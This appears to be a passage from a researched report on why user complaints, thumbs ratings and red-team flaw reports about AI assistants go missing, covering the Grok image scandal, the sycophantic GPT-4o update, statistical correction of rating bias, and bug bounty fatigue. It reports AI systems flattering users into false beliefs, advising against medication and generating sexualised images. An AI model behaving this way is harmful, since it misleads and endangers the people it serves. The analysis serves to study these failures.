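In one of the complaints, a mother in Utah said ChatGPT was advising her son to stop taking his prescribed medication. She could see the effect on him, but the conversation was in his account. A relative in her position may have no link or transcript to submit, which makes it hard to use a form designed for reporting specific pieces of content.

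The FTC didn't have to verify these stories before recording them, and 200 complaints can't show how common such harm is. But they do show that a company's own report count can fall, or stay low, while people are still willing to complain. These people wrote to a federal agency, which takes more effort than filling in a form inside ChatGPT, because they had lost confidence in OpenAI or had never found a way to contact it.

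In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, to alter photographs of women and children to show them undressed or in revealing clothes. Grok posted many of the results publicly, so victims and bystanders could report them like any other post on X.

A woman who sued Grok's developer, xAI, in January said that she had reported sexualised images of herself and that X first told her they didn't break its rules. The company later promised not to let people use or alter her image without her consent, she said, but Grok kept producing such images. These are allegations in a lawsuit, but if they are accurate, either the rejection or the broken promise could discourage a person from reporting again. In mid-January, after governments and regulators had objected, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

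The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The estimate doesn't depend on user reports, so researchers could compare it with the number of reports X received about those images if X published that number. However, some of the images may have shown consenting adults or people who don't exist.

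### When the law requires an answer

Europeans who reported those images had a legal right to a response. Under Article 16 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, anyone can notify a hosting service, which stores information that users provide, of content they consider illegal. If they leave contact details, the company must confirm that it has received the notice, decide what to do, and tell them the decision and how to challenge it. It must do this without undue delay, but the law sets no fixed deadline.

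X is clearly a hosting service. OpenAI acts like one when it stores a shared chat or a customised GPT and shows it to other people. It is less clear whether a model's answer in a private conversation counts as hosted content, because the user supplied only the prompt. Article 16 also covers only illegal content. Telling a man that he has discovered a world-changing formula may be dangerous, but it isn't obviously illegal, so Brooks might have had no right to a decision even if he had lived in Europe.

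In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including images made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Congress gave them until 19 May 2026 to set up the process, so the 48-hour limit didn't yet bind X when Grok's images spread that January.

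The Act covers services open to the public that mainly provide a forum for material from users. That includes social networks, but probably not a chatbot that produces an image in a private conversation and shows it only to the person who asked. Someone whose picture a stranger has altered this way may not learn about it until the stranger posts it. She would then send her request to the site where it appeared, and the company whose chatbot made the image might never hear from her.

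The two laws also differ in what people learn after they report something. Europeans receive an explanation even if the company leaves the content up. The American Act doesn't require the platform to reply, though the person who reported an image can check whether it is gone. The Kampala results suggest that explanations and visible removals together would encourage reporting, but they don't show which matters more.

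Britain's Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to let people report illegal content and to run a complaints process. OpenAI's British form has a narrower purpose, which the company describes as letting users complain that it isn't meeting its obligations under the Act.

### Whether anyone can calculate a reporting rate

The Digital Services Act also requires hosting services, except small ones, to report at least once a year how many notices they received, what action they took on them and the median time they took to act. OpenAI and Anthropic publish European transparency reports because of this requirement.

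A reader can use such figures to work out how often a notice leads to action, but not how often people report the harms they notice, because the figures leave out the harms that went unreported.

A low rate of action is also hard to interpret. The company may be neglecting valid reports, or people may be using the form for complaints that don't belong there, as often happened at Facebook. The European figures also leave out much of what matters for AI assistants. An email to support about a frightening conversation may never become a formal notice, and then it isn't counted, even if someone answers it.

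Public cases don't supply the missing number either. Nolan writes that by October 2025, researchers knew of at least 17 reported instances of people developing delusions after long conversations with chatbots. That count includes only people whose stories somebody made public.

No published study seems to have measured reporting fatigue among users of AI assistants. A researcher would have to follow people after their first report and see whether those who got a real answer were more likely to report the next harm they noticed. Companies already know which signed-in accounts have sent reports and what replies they received, but they would have to ask those users about any harms they later noticed and decided not to report.

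## What thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings miss

When Allan Brooks complained to OpenAI about what ChatGPT had done to him, OpenAI suggested in one reply that he click thumbs-down on bad answers. A click takes far less effort than an email, so ratings may bring in feedback from some people who would never fill in a report form. But users rate very few answers, and they may give a thumbs-up to an answer that harms them.

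### What happens to a rating

Anthropic says that clicking either thumb in Claude anonymously shares the full text of the conversation with the company. It warns that people who rate conversations may not be typical users, and that they probably choose ones that went unusually well or badly.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two uses for ratings. Before releasing a new version of ChatGPT, the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small group of users and looks at their ratings and other signs of what they prefer. OpenAI has also used ratings in training, to teach the model which kinds of answer to give.

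The clearest evidence that users rate few answers comes from a workplace product. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers at Google who used the company's internal coding assistant between March and May 2025. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and only 2% of conversations contained a rating.

The developers expressed opinions more often in their messages to the assistant than through ratings. One wrote, "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" Nam and colleagues used an AI model to classify the sentiment of each follow-up message. It found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had ratings. About seven in eight of these were negative. In a sample that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the model's labels matched theirs 75% of the time.

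People who complain this way want the assistant to fix its answer, so they have a reason to complain even if they expect nothing from the company. Reporting fatigue should therefore affect these messages less than it affects ratings. But the method can't detect someone who gets one bad answer and leaves, and about a third of the conversations contained only one message from the user.

A company could also ask an AI model, instead of users, to judge every answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had a model revise answers both with a user's feedback and from the conversation alone. It concluded that user feedback contains information LLMs can't detect, which suggests that a company can't fully replace the feedback it loses.

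### Rating without getting a reply

An early survey suggests that many people kept rating ChatGPT's responses after seeing that nobody answered, whereas reporting fatigue seems to make people stop filing reports. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, within six months of the product's launch. Of these, 400 had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 53% of the 400 said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT.

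Clicking a thumb also opened a comment box, which 152 people had used. Only 17 of them (11.2%) had received any follow-up from OpenAI; 15 were satisfied with it and none was dissatisfied. Yet 79% of all respondents said they were likely to submit feedback in future.

The cost-benefit model could explain this. A click takes almost no effort, so even a small chance of improving ChatGPT may justify it. The commenters' most common motive was to contribute to the development of AI, and people can believe they are doing that without ever getting a reply. Expecting a reply may therefore matter less for one-click ratings than for reports.

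The survey can't confirm this. Seventeen people are too few to show whether a reply encouraged anyone to comment again, and Cooper and Zafiroglu reported follow-up only for people who had written comments. They also recruited many respondents through forums for active ChatGPT users and screened others by asking whether they had given feedback, so people who had stopped using ChatGPT were unlikely to be in the sample.

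Among the 78 respondents who explained why they had never given feedback, 27 hadn't known that they could, and only one was dissatisfied and thought feedback wouldn't lead to improvements. These answers don't rule out fatigue, because anyone who had given feedback and then tired of it wouldn't be in this group. Such people might be among the 8% of all respondents who said they were unlikely to give feedback in future.

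The large gap between these enthusiastic raters and the Google developers, who rated 0.6% of turns, comes partly from the question. Someone who rates one answer in a session of twenty could truthfully say that she gave a rating that time. Cooper and Zafiroglu also relied on people's memories and sought out those who gave feedback, while Nam and colleagues counted people's clicks as they worked.

For a company looking for harm, what people comment on matters as much as how often they comment. Cooper and Zafiroglu scored commenters' motives, giving extra weight to each person's main motive. Contributing to AI development scored 159, reporting a bug scored 74, and expressing social or ethical concerns scored 32, the lowest of any named motive. OpenAI had specifically asked for feedback about harmful answers when it launched ChatGPT, and had run a competition with prizes of $500 in credits.

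Cooper and Zafiroglu blame the design of the feedback features, which they think encourages users to see themselves as testers of a product's performance. But most of the commenters may have run into more bugs than ethical problems. Either way, a company that wanted to learn about harm from these comments would have had to find it among many more technical complaints.

### When only the disappointed give up

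Companies often look at the share of ratings that are negative. Whether fatigue distorts this share depends on who gets tired.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant gives 1,000,000 answers in a month and 5% of them are bad. Users give a thumbs-down to 2% of the bad answers and a thumbs-up to 0.5% of the good ones. The company receives 1,000 thumbs-downs and 4,750 thumbs-ups, so 17% of its ratings are negative.

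Now suppose that people who got bad answers see no improvement and mostly stop clicking, so only 0.4% of bad answers get a thumbs-down. Thumbs-downs fall to 200 and the negative share falls to 4%, although the assistant is no better.

| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Negative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4,750 | 1,000 | 17% |
| Disappointed users give up | 4,750 | 200 | 4% |
| Everyone rates half as often | 2,375 | 500 | 17% |

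The last row shows that the negative share doesn't change if satisfied and dissatisfied users lose interest in rating equally. The count of thumbs-downs would fall by half in that case, so the share is the better measure. But neither measure is reliable if only dissatisfied users lose interest, and the company might not notice the problem because the total number of ratings would fall by just 14%.

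After the disappointed users stop rating answers, the share of bad answers could rise to 21%, about four times what it was at the start, before the negative share of ratings returned to 17%.

The second month's figure of 4% is closer to the true 5% than the original 17% was. Before users grew tired, the ratings exaggerated the problem because users were four times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one. Fatigue happened to cancel most of that exaggeration. A manager who saw only the second month would have a fairly accurate idea of how many answers were bad, but one who compared the two months would wrongly think the assistant had improved a great deal.

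A drop from 2% to 0.4% is larger than any effect in the studies of potholes and rubbish. If bad answers got 36% fewer thumbs-downs, matching the gap on FixMyStreet, the negative share would fall from 17% to 12%.

### Why ratings alone can't give the true figure

Ratings may exaggerate dissatisfaction even more at a real company. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes a deployed system in which 34% of answers seemed satisfactory based on the ratings, but the corrected figure was 83%. A company that relied on the uncorrected ratings could spend months repairing a system that mostly worked.

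The two Cisco researchers took this example from Gupta and Morandi (2025), in *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*. They don't say what the system did or how anyone checked the 83%, and their word for it, "recovered", suggests that it is an estimate. The example illustrates how far apart the two figures can be, but it can't establish how far apart they usually are.

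Users decide whether to rate an answer partly based on how good it was, so the missing ratings aren't a random selection. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", a form of selection bias. If a computer fault deleted half of all ratings at random, the other half would still give roughly the right average. But when quality affects which answers get rated, the average estimates the quality of those answers rather than of all answers.

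Morandi and Viswanathan begin by correcting for topic. Suppose that 90% of questions are about coding and 10% are about health, and that the assistant answers 90% of the coding questions well but only half of the health questions. If people rate health answers nine times as often, each topic supplies half of the ratings. The ratings would be 70% positive, even though 86% of all answers are good (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%). The company can fix this by calculating the positive share for each topic and weighting it by the topic's share of all questions.

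Their model does this in two stages, after software has sorted the conversations into topics:

ratings in a topic ~ Binomial(answers in the topic, *s*)

thumbs-ups in a topic ~ Binomial(ratings in the topic, *q*)

The first stage estimates *s*, the chance that an answer on that topic gets a rating. The second estimates *q*, the share of answers on that topic that are good. For topics with few ratings, the model also uses data from other topics, so that three thumbs-downs on an obscure topic don't produce an estimate that every answer there is bad.

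Weighting ratings by topic assumes that within a topic, users are as likely to rate good answers as bad ones. If people who get bad health advice rate it more often than people who get good advice, weighting the topics correctly won't fix that bias.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested how much this matters by simulating user ratings on a public collection of AI answers that GPT-4 had already scored. They counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as good, which made 62% of the answers good. Then they hid the scores and simulated users who rated only some of the answers. For each topic, they randomly set how much more likely users were to rate a bad answer than a good one, up to ten times.

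Only 26% of the simulated ratings were positive. The two-stage model raised the estimate to 36%, with a range of 33% to 40%, still far below the true figure of 62%. In 50 repetitions with different random draws, the model's range never included the true figure.

A more flexible version allowed users to respond to good and bad answers at different rates in every topic, and it did no better. Its estimate was 30%, with a range of 14% to 53%. The problem is that the company observes only two quantities:

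thumbs-ups ÷ answers = share good × rate at which users rate good answers

thumbs-downs ÷ answers = share bad × rate at which users rate bad answers

The share that is bad is just whatever isn't good, which leaves three unknowns and only two equations. Many different situations would produce identical ratings. The 1,000 thumbs-downs and 4,750 thumbs-ups from the invented example could come from any of these:

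| Share of answers that are bad | Users rate this share of good answers | Users rate this share of bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.48% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.50% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.95% | 0.2% |

The top row describes an excellent assistant whose few disappointed users readily complain, while the bottom row describes one that gives bad answers half the time but gets almost no complaints. Collecting another million ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, because the company would only measure the same two quantities more precisely.

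The company needs outside information about who responds. If *k* is the number of times likelier users are to rate a bad answer than a good one, then:

bad answers ÷ good answers = (thumbs-downs ÷ thumbs-ups) ÷ *k*

In the example *k* is 4, which gives the correct 5%. Morandi and Viswanathan's best model uses the rough starting assumptions that *k* is around 2.5 and that users rate about 7% of good answers. With these, its estimate rose to 55%, and its range of 38% to 72% included the true figure in all 50 repetitions.

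The test favoured the method, though. The researchers simulated users who rated between 2% and 12% of good answers, depending on the topic, and 7% is the middle of that range. The result therefore shows that the method works when the outside information is about right. When they simulated users who rated good and bad answers equally often, the raw ratings were off by only 2.5 percentage points, and the model's correction increased the error to 12.5 points.

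A company with no independent checks also needs a way to estimate *k*. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest using the ratio of thumbs-downs to thumbs-ups, which is correct if half of all answers are good. They argue that the error is tolerable if between 30% and 70% of answers are good, which they consider a generous range for a commercial product. Yet the corrected figure for their own example of a deployed system was 83%. For the invented assistant, this method would give a *k* of 0.21, and a company that took it literally would conclude that half of its answers were bad.

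Morandi and Viswanathan advise companies to set these assumptions once and keep them for as long as the rating buttons stay the same. But fatigue can change *k* even when the buttons don't change. In the example, *k* falls from 4 to 0.8 when disappointed users give up. Even after correcting for selection bias, a company that still believed *k* was 4 would estimate that only 1% of its answers were bad and report a fivefold improvement that never happened. To avoid this, it would have to keep checking *k* against something other than ratings, such as a random sample of conversations.

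### Harm that gets a thumbs-up

All of these calculations assume that users recognize bad answers. For some harms they don't, and the ratings are then wrong even if every user leaves a rating.

The clearest evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude. They analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, a separate sample from the 1.5 million conversations behind their headline rates. They compared the thumbs-up rate in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion to the rate across all rated conversations.

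The risky conversations had a higher share of thumbs-ups, whether the risk was to users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. The pattern was similar across topics, so it isn't just that users rate conversations about relationships higher than those about code.

The researchers then looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. The share of thumbs-ups was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or adopted value judgments that weren't theirs.

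This reversal is less informative than it looks because the researchers often identified these cases by the regret users expressed in the conversation, and people who regret a conversation are less likely to give it a thumbs-up. Many others may have regretted what they did without going back to tell Claude. In the version of ChatGPT that Cooper and Zafiroglu studied, users couldn't change a submitted rating, so a thumbs-up would have stayed in the data even after the user changed her mind.

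Users who came to believe something false, by contrast, gave more thumbs-ups than average, even when they seemed to have acted on the belief. In the larger sample, some had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and most still believed what Claude had confirmed. A typical phrase from these users was "you've opened my eyes".

The users who gave these thumbs-ups were still rating and thought they had nothing to complain about, so fatigue doesn't explain their ratings. In the chain from harm to report, these cases are lost because users don't notice the harm. A company could thank every rater and act on every thumbs-down without learning about these cases any sooner. If 1,000 of the invented assistant's million answers strengthened a delusion and 1% of those got a thumbs-up, the company would receive 10 extra thumbs-ups and have no reason to look at them.

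The comparison includes only people who chose to rate, and someone who was upset by a conversation may have closed it without clicking anything. It also matches each rating to a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up may have been for a recipe in the middle and not the flattery at the end. Nor does it show how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Still, if users generally disliked this kind of conversation, the ratings should have shown it.

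Ratings may be misleading about misuse for a similar reason. Someone a chatbot has helped to do harm is unlikely to give it a thumbs-down. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined feedback that people expressed in their messages in two collections of chatbot conversations. The user messages whose answers drew positive feedback were slightly more toxic than messages chosen at random. One possible explanation is that some people who ask for something nasty are pleased to get it, though a toxic message isn't necessarily an attempt at misuse.

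### When ratings train the model

A misleading rating can do more damage when a company uses it to train its model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If thumbs-ups are one of those signals, the model learns to write what raters like, whether or not it is good for them.

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more prone to pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people's mental health.

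The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. But it didn't publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings from the update's other changes, which included how the model used its memory of past conversations.

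OpenAI's checks before the release relied partly on the same kind of evidence. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, which is to be expected if the company had just trained it to get thumbs-ups. Using ratings for both training and testing made the test poorly suited to catching answers that users liked but shouldn't have received.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went with the positive results from users and automated tests and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call". None of its pre-release tests had specifically measured sycophancy.

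OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and by Sunday had decided something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The company says user feedback was among the evidence it reviewed that weekend, so users helped reveal the problem. It doesn't say whether that feedback came through thumbs-downs, written complaints or posts elsewhere.

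Nothing in this account suggests that reporting fatigue played a part, since the problem came from users who were pleased, but fatigue could make such a failure more likely. When the disappointed users in the invented example stop clicking, the training data loses 80% of its thumbs-downs and keeps all of its thumbs-ups. Training a model on those ratings would do less to discourage the answers that drove people to give up. The effect would depend on how much weight the company gave to ratings compared with its other signals.

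Training doesn't necessarily reproduce everything raters like. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might lead a model to distort a user's beliefs or take over a decision. They kept the 360 most likely to produce such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the best. The selected answers were about as likely to be harmful in this way as answers picked at random. The preference model hadn't learned the strong preference for such answers that the thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it hadn't learned to avoid them either.

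After the failure, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when its A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. Those volunteers may write more useful comments than people who click a thumb in passing, but they would still be a self-selected group.

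## Flaw reports from red-teamers and outside researchers

Red-teamers, bounty hunters and academic researchers may spend weeks on a flaw that few users would notice. When their reports stop, a company can't easily tell whether they found nothing, stopped looking or stopped reporting what they found.

### From submission to payment

A researcher who discovers that an assistant will show her another customer's files reports it by filling in a form that describes the fault, the model and the steps to reproduce it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. The shortest form had seven fields and was OpenAI's page on Bugcrowd, which, like HackerOne, runs bounty programmes for other companies. The longest, at the research organisation MITRE, had 53.

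Next, staff at the company or the platform triage the reports, sorting them by validity and urgency. They try to reproduce each fault, and check that nobody has already reported it and that it is in scope, meaning that the programme accepts this kind of fault in this product. The company then decides how serious the fault is, which usually determines the reward. Engineers fix it, and the company pays the researcher or credits her publicly.

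A researcher who reports a flaw may hear nothing for weeks, or may learn that someone else reported it first, which often means no payment. Whether a report is accepted also depends on who reads it. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why reviewers reject bounty reports, describes a largely manual process in which differences in expertise often lead to inconsistent judgments.

Flaws in a model's behaviour can be harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. If a bug exposes private files, an engineer can correct the code. If an assistant sometimes gives dangerous advice, the company may have to retrain the model or add a filter, and the advice could still reappear. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation for excluding such problems from its bounty programme: they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed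 directly". Someone who reports one may never hear that it has been fixed.

### What testers need in return

Paid red-teamers earn a salary or a fee whether or not they find anything. They need access to the system and clear instructions, and probably some sign that the company listens. OpenAI overrode testers' doubts before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A contractor overruled in this way still gets paid for the next job, but might not bother to write up the next vague worry.

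Bounty hunters earn money only if the company accepts their report and nobody else reported the same flaw first. They need to know what is in scope before they start, and they need a prompt decision because they have already done the work.

Unpaid researchers often want to publish what they find, so they need permission to do so and credit for the discovery. They also need a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI flaws included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, nine allowed public disclosure and three let people report anonymously.

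### Why bug hunters lose patience

The best evidence on what frustrates red-teamers and outside researchers comes from people who hunt ordinary software bugs. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (USENIX Security 2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 hunters to list in their own words what attracted them to bounty programmes, what they found difficult and why they left. The researchers condensed the answers into 54 factors, which 159 hunters rated in a second survey. They also interviewed 24 hunters.

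Poor responsiveness ranked first among 16 challenges, and dissatisfaction with the response, such as a lower reward than expected, ranked second. In the first survey, 30 of the 56 bug hunters had mentioned poor responsiveness unprompted.

The researchers gave each challenge a score, *π*, based on how often hunters rated it above the others. The chance that a hunter rates challenge *j* above challenge *k* is then:

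*π*ⱼ ÷ (*π*ⱼ + *π*ₖ)

Poor responsiveness scored 0.130, dissatisfaction with responses 0.120 and legal threats 0.028. By this formula, a hunter would rate slow or missing replies above legal threats 82% of the time, but above a disappointing reply only 52% of the time. A company that replied quickly but poorly would therefore solve only part of the problem.

Hunters didn't agree on what a prompt response was. Five of those interviewed meant the time until payment, while others meant the time until the first reply, the decision on severity or the repair. Four would accept a late payment if the company kept them informed. Five described programmes that didn't reply at all. One of these hunters said that managers had closed valid reports without giving a reason and that they then "totally ignore my comment".

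The ranking shows what hunters find hard, but not what makes them quit. The first survey had a separate question about reasons for leaving, but the answers overlapped so much with the general complaints that the researchers merged the two lists. They also recruited mostly people who were still hunting, many of them through bug reports published in the first half of 2020. Like the interviews with social media users, the study collected little information from people who had given up.

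Two of the hunters interviewed said they might keep a possible bug to themselves to avoid an argument about whether it was in scope. A hunter who does this is still active and may report other bugs, so the company has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Unlike Kampala's residents, who had only one city government to tell about their rubbish, bug hunters who lose patience with one company can also switch to another. A company can therefore lose its testers while the total number of bug hunters stays the same.

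### AI flaws that no programme wants

Many programmes also don't accept reports of AI flaws. Piao and colleagues examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

The policies that did mention AI faults most often accepted reports of those that resemble ordinary security problems. Nine accepted reports of unauthorised access to data, and none excluded them. Three accepted reports of jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, and eight refused them. Only one accepted reports of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and six refused them.

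Eight companies, including OpenAI, directed people reporting such problems to a separate form or email address that offered no reward. These figures describe policies up to August 2025, which companies were changing often. Refusing to pay can be sensible, since a bounty for every false statement by a chatbot would be expensive. But a researcher who sees "out of scope" may reasonably conclude that the company doesn't want to hear about the problem at all.

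About 65% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws included a commitment on response times, compared with 31% of those that did not. Piao and colleagues studied what companies promised, not whether they kept those promises. There is still no equivalent of Akgul and colleagues' ranking for AI, and Piao and colleagues call for research on bug hunters' experiences of reporting AI flaws.

Some people never file a report. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, and found that many AI researchers didn't know about the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. Others had found a flaw that affected several companies' models and asked where to report it. They were often told to report it to each company separately, because there is little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

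Longpre and colleagues think this duplicated work probably discourages reporting. They built a single form that has six required fields and can send one report to many organisations. It accepts flaws of every kind, not just security vulnerabilities, as Longpre and others proposed in 2025. Security researchers tried early versions with real flaws they had already found, but nobody has yet tested whether the form leads people to report more flaws.

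A shorter form also moves work to the reviewers. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they needed to know the exact model version and whether the person had used it through a website, an API (a connection for other software) or another company's product. Most forms didn't ask for all of this. A company that leaves out these questions may get more reports but take longer to answer each one.

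### Two days at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a rare public test of flaw reporting for a language model. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

Participants had to show that OLMo behaved in ways that contradicted its published documentation. The judges assessed whether each flaw was important, supported by the evidence and contrary to the documentation. They gave a full review only to reports that passed quick initial checks.

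Most reports went back to the participants after the first check, most often because they showed a single example of a known kind of failure when the judges wanted evidence of a systematic one. If a company says its filter blocks most harmful requests, one request that gets through doesn't contradict the claim, but fifty out of a hundred on the same subject might.

Many participants were used to ordinary security work, where one successful attack is enough, and the rejections frustrated them. During the first day, the judges introduced a $50 award for interesting single examples and kept a $500 award for systematic flaws. But participants could produce large numbers of single jailbreaks, so the judges had stopped paying for them by the end of the day.

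One security engineer experienced all of these changes. The judges first rejected his single examples, then began paying for them, then stopped. After several conversations with them, he learned to demonstrate systematic flaws, won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus, and earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. That is their opinion about one man, but it fits the idea that a small, quick reward can keep someone submitting reports until he learns what the reviewers want.

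Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The documentation had seemed to allow this use, so the organisers changed it to rule out legal advice. This result was prompt and visible, but it did not change the model's behaviour.

The organisers had assembled four separate pieces of software in three months, and participants had no proper way to label the model's answers as safe or unsafe. While reading the reports, the judges also discovered that they had connected OLMo's safety filter more permissively than they intended. McGregor and colleagues say the event wouldn't have succeeded without face-to-face help. An AI company that takes reports online from around the world can't settle every misunderstanding in person.

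### What an empty inbox proves

When nobody submits a flaw, a company may conclude that its model is safe. The strength of that conclusion depends on how much testing took place and how many findings people sent in. If flaws turn up independently and at a steady rate, the chance of receiving no reports is:

P(no reports) = e^(−*h* × *f* × *s*)

Here *h* is the number of hours people spend testing, *f* is the number of flaws they find per hour, and *s* is the share of those flaws they submit. If testers find one flaw per 100 hours and work for 300 hours, they find three flaws on average. The chance of receiving no reports is 5% if they submit every flaw they find and 55% if they submit a fifth of them.

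| Hours of testing | Share of findings submitted | Average number of reports | Chance of no reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | All | 3 | 5% |
| 300 | One in five | 0.6 | 55% |
| 60 | All | 0.6 | 55% |
| 1,500 | One in five | 3 | 5% |

The second and third rows give the same result, so the company can't tell from its inbox whether testers are not reporting most of their findings or have cut their testing by four-fifths. If they are not reporting them, the company needs five times as much testing for an empty inbox to be as reassuring as before.

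Suppose the company initially thinks testers are equally likely to find flaws at a rate of one per 100 hours or one per 1,000 hours. After 300 hours without a report, it should be 94% confident in the lower rate if testers report every flaw they find, but only 63% confident if they report a fifth of them.

Real flaws turn up less evenly. A tester who finds one weakness may quickly find several related ones, while everyone else finds none. For the same average number of flaws, this clustering makes an empty inbox more likely and therefore less informative.

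A company usually knows how many hours its paid red-teamers worked, but not how long outsiders spent testing. The software at DEF CON recorded every prompt and answer, so the organisers could have seen how much testing took place even without any reports. A company with similar records could estimate *h*, but it would still have to find out what people noticed but did not report.

### When AI tools multiply the reports

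In 2026, many programmes received far too many reports. AI tools had made it easy to write a convincing report, and increasingly easy to find a real flaw. Most of the evidence concerns flaws in ordinary software, but AI companies use some of the same bounty platforms.

The volunteers who maintain curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, began paying bounties for vulnerability reports in 2019. Over the next five and a half years they received 477 reports, of which about 15% described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 that share fell below 5%. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, a post on his blog daniel.haxx.se, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the payments would stop on 31 January 2026. He blamed "AI slop", poor reports by humans, and people who seemed more interested in finding fault than in helping.

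Three or four members of a seven-person team spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report. Even at the low end, with three people spending half an hour each, the team would need about 10 hours of work per real vulnerability when 15% of reports are valid, and 30 hours when 5% are. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

Other programmes soon paused too. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd, whose clients include OpenAI, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March. Most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounties in April because of a "massive increase of low-quality reports".

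The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid researchers more than $1.5 million since 2012, stopped taking submissions for a different reason. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that AI was increasing the "coverage and speed" of discovery. Until then, 80% of the fund's payouts had gone to finding flaws and 20% to fixing them. The pause also ended payments at Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* attributes the decision to the loss of outside money.

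A team can find fewer real flaws when it receives more reports, even if more of those reports are valid. Suppose a team can review 20 reports a week. It receives 15, of which three are valid, and finds all three. Then AI tools raise the total to 60 a week, of which six are valid. If the team reviews reports in the order they arrive, it now finds only two valid ones a week. After ten weeks, 400 reports are waiting, and someone who submits a new one will wait about 20 weeks for an answer.

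The team could review reports from proven hunters first. McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system for this purpose, and Bugcrowd already has one. But Stenberg found that reputation scores barely deterred newcomers, who could open another account. Talented beginners would also wait longest for a review, and hunters told Akgul and colleagues that companies didn't take people without a reputation seriously.

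Reviewers can no longer rely on good writing as a sign of careful work. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes how the main difficulty has moved from spotting obviously bad reports to checking whether well-organised ones describe real flaws. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) found that open-source maintainers rejected about 24% of AI-generated reproducers (material meant to make a bug reappear), compared with 5% of other reproducers.

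Those figures also mean that maintainers didn't reject about three-quarters of the AI-generated reports. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that AI-assisted reports to curl had improved so much by mid-2026 that its maintainers were spending "multiple hours a day looking at good bug reports". Even good reports add work, because somebody has to read them and fix the flaws.

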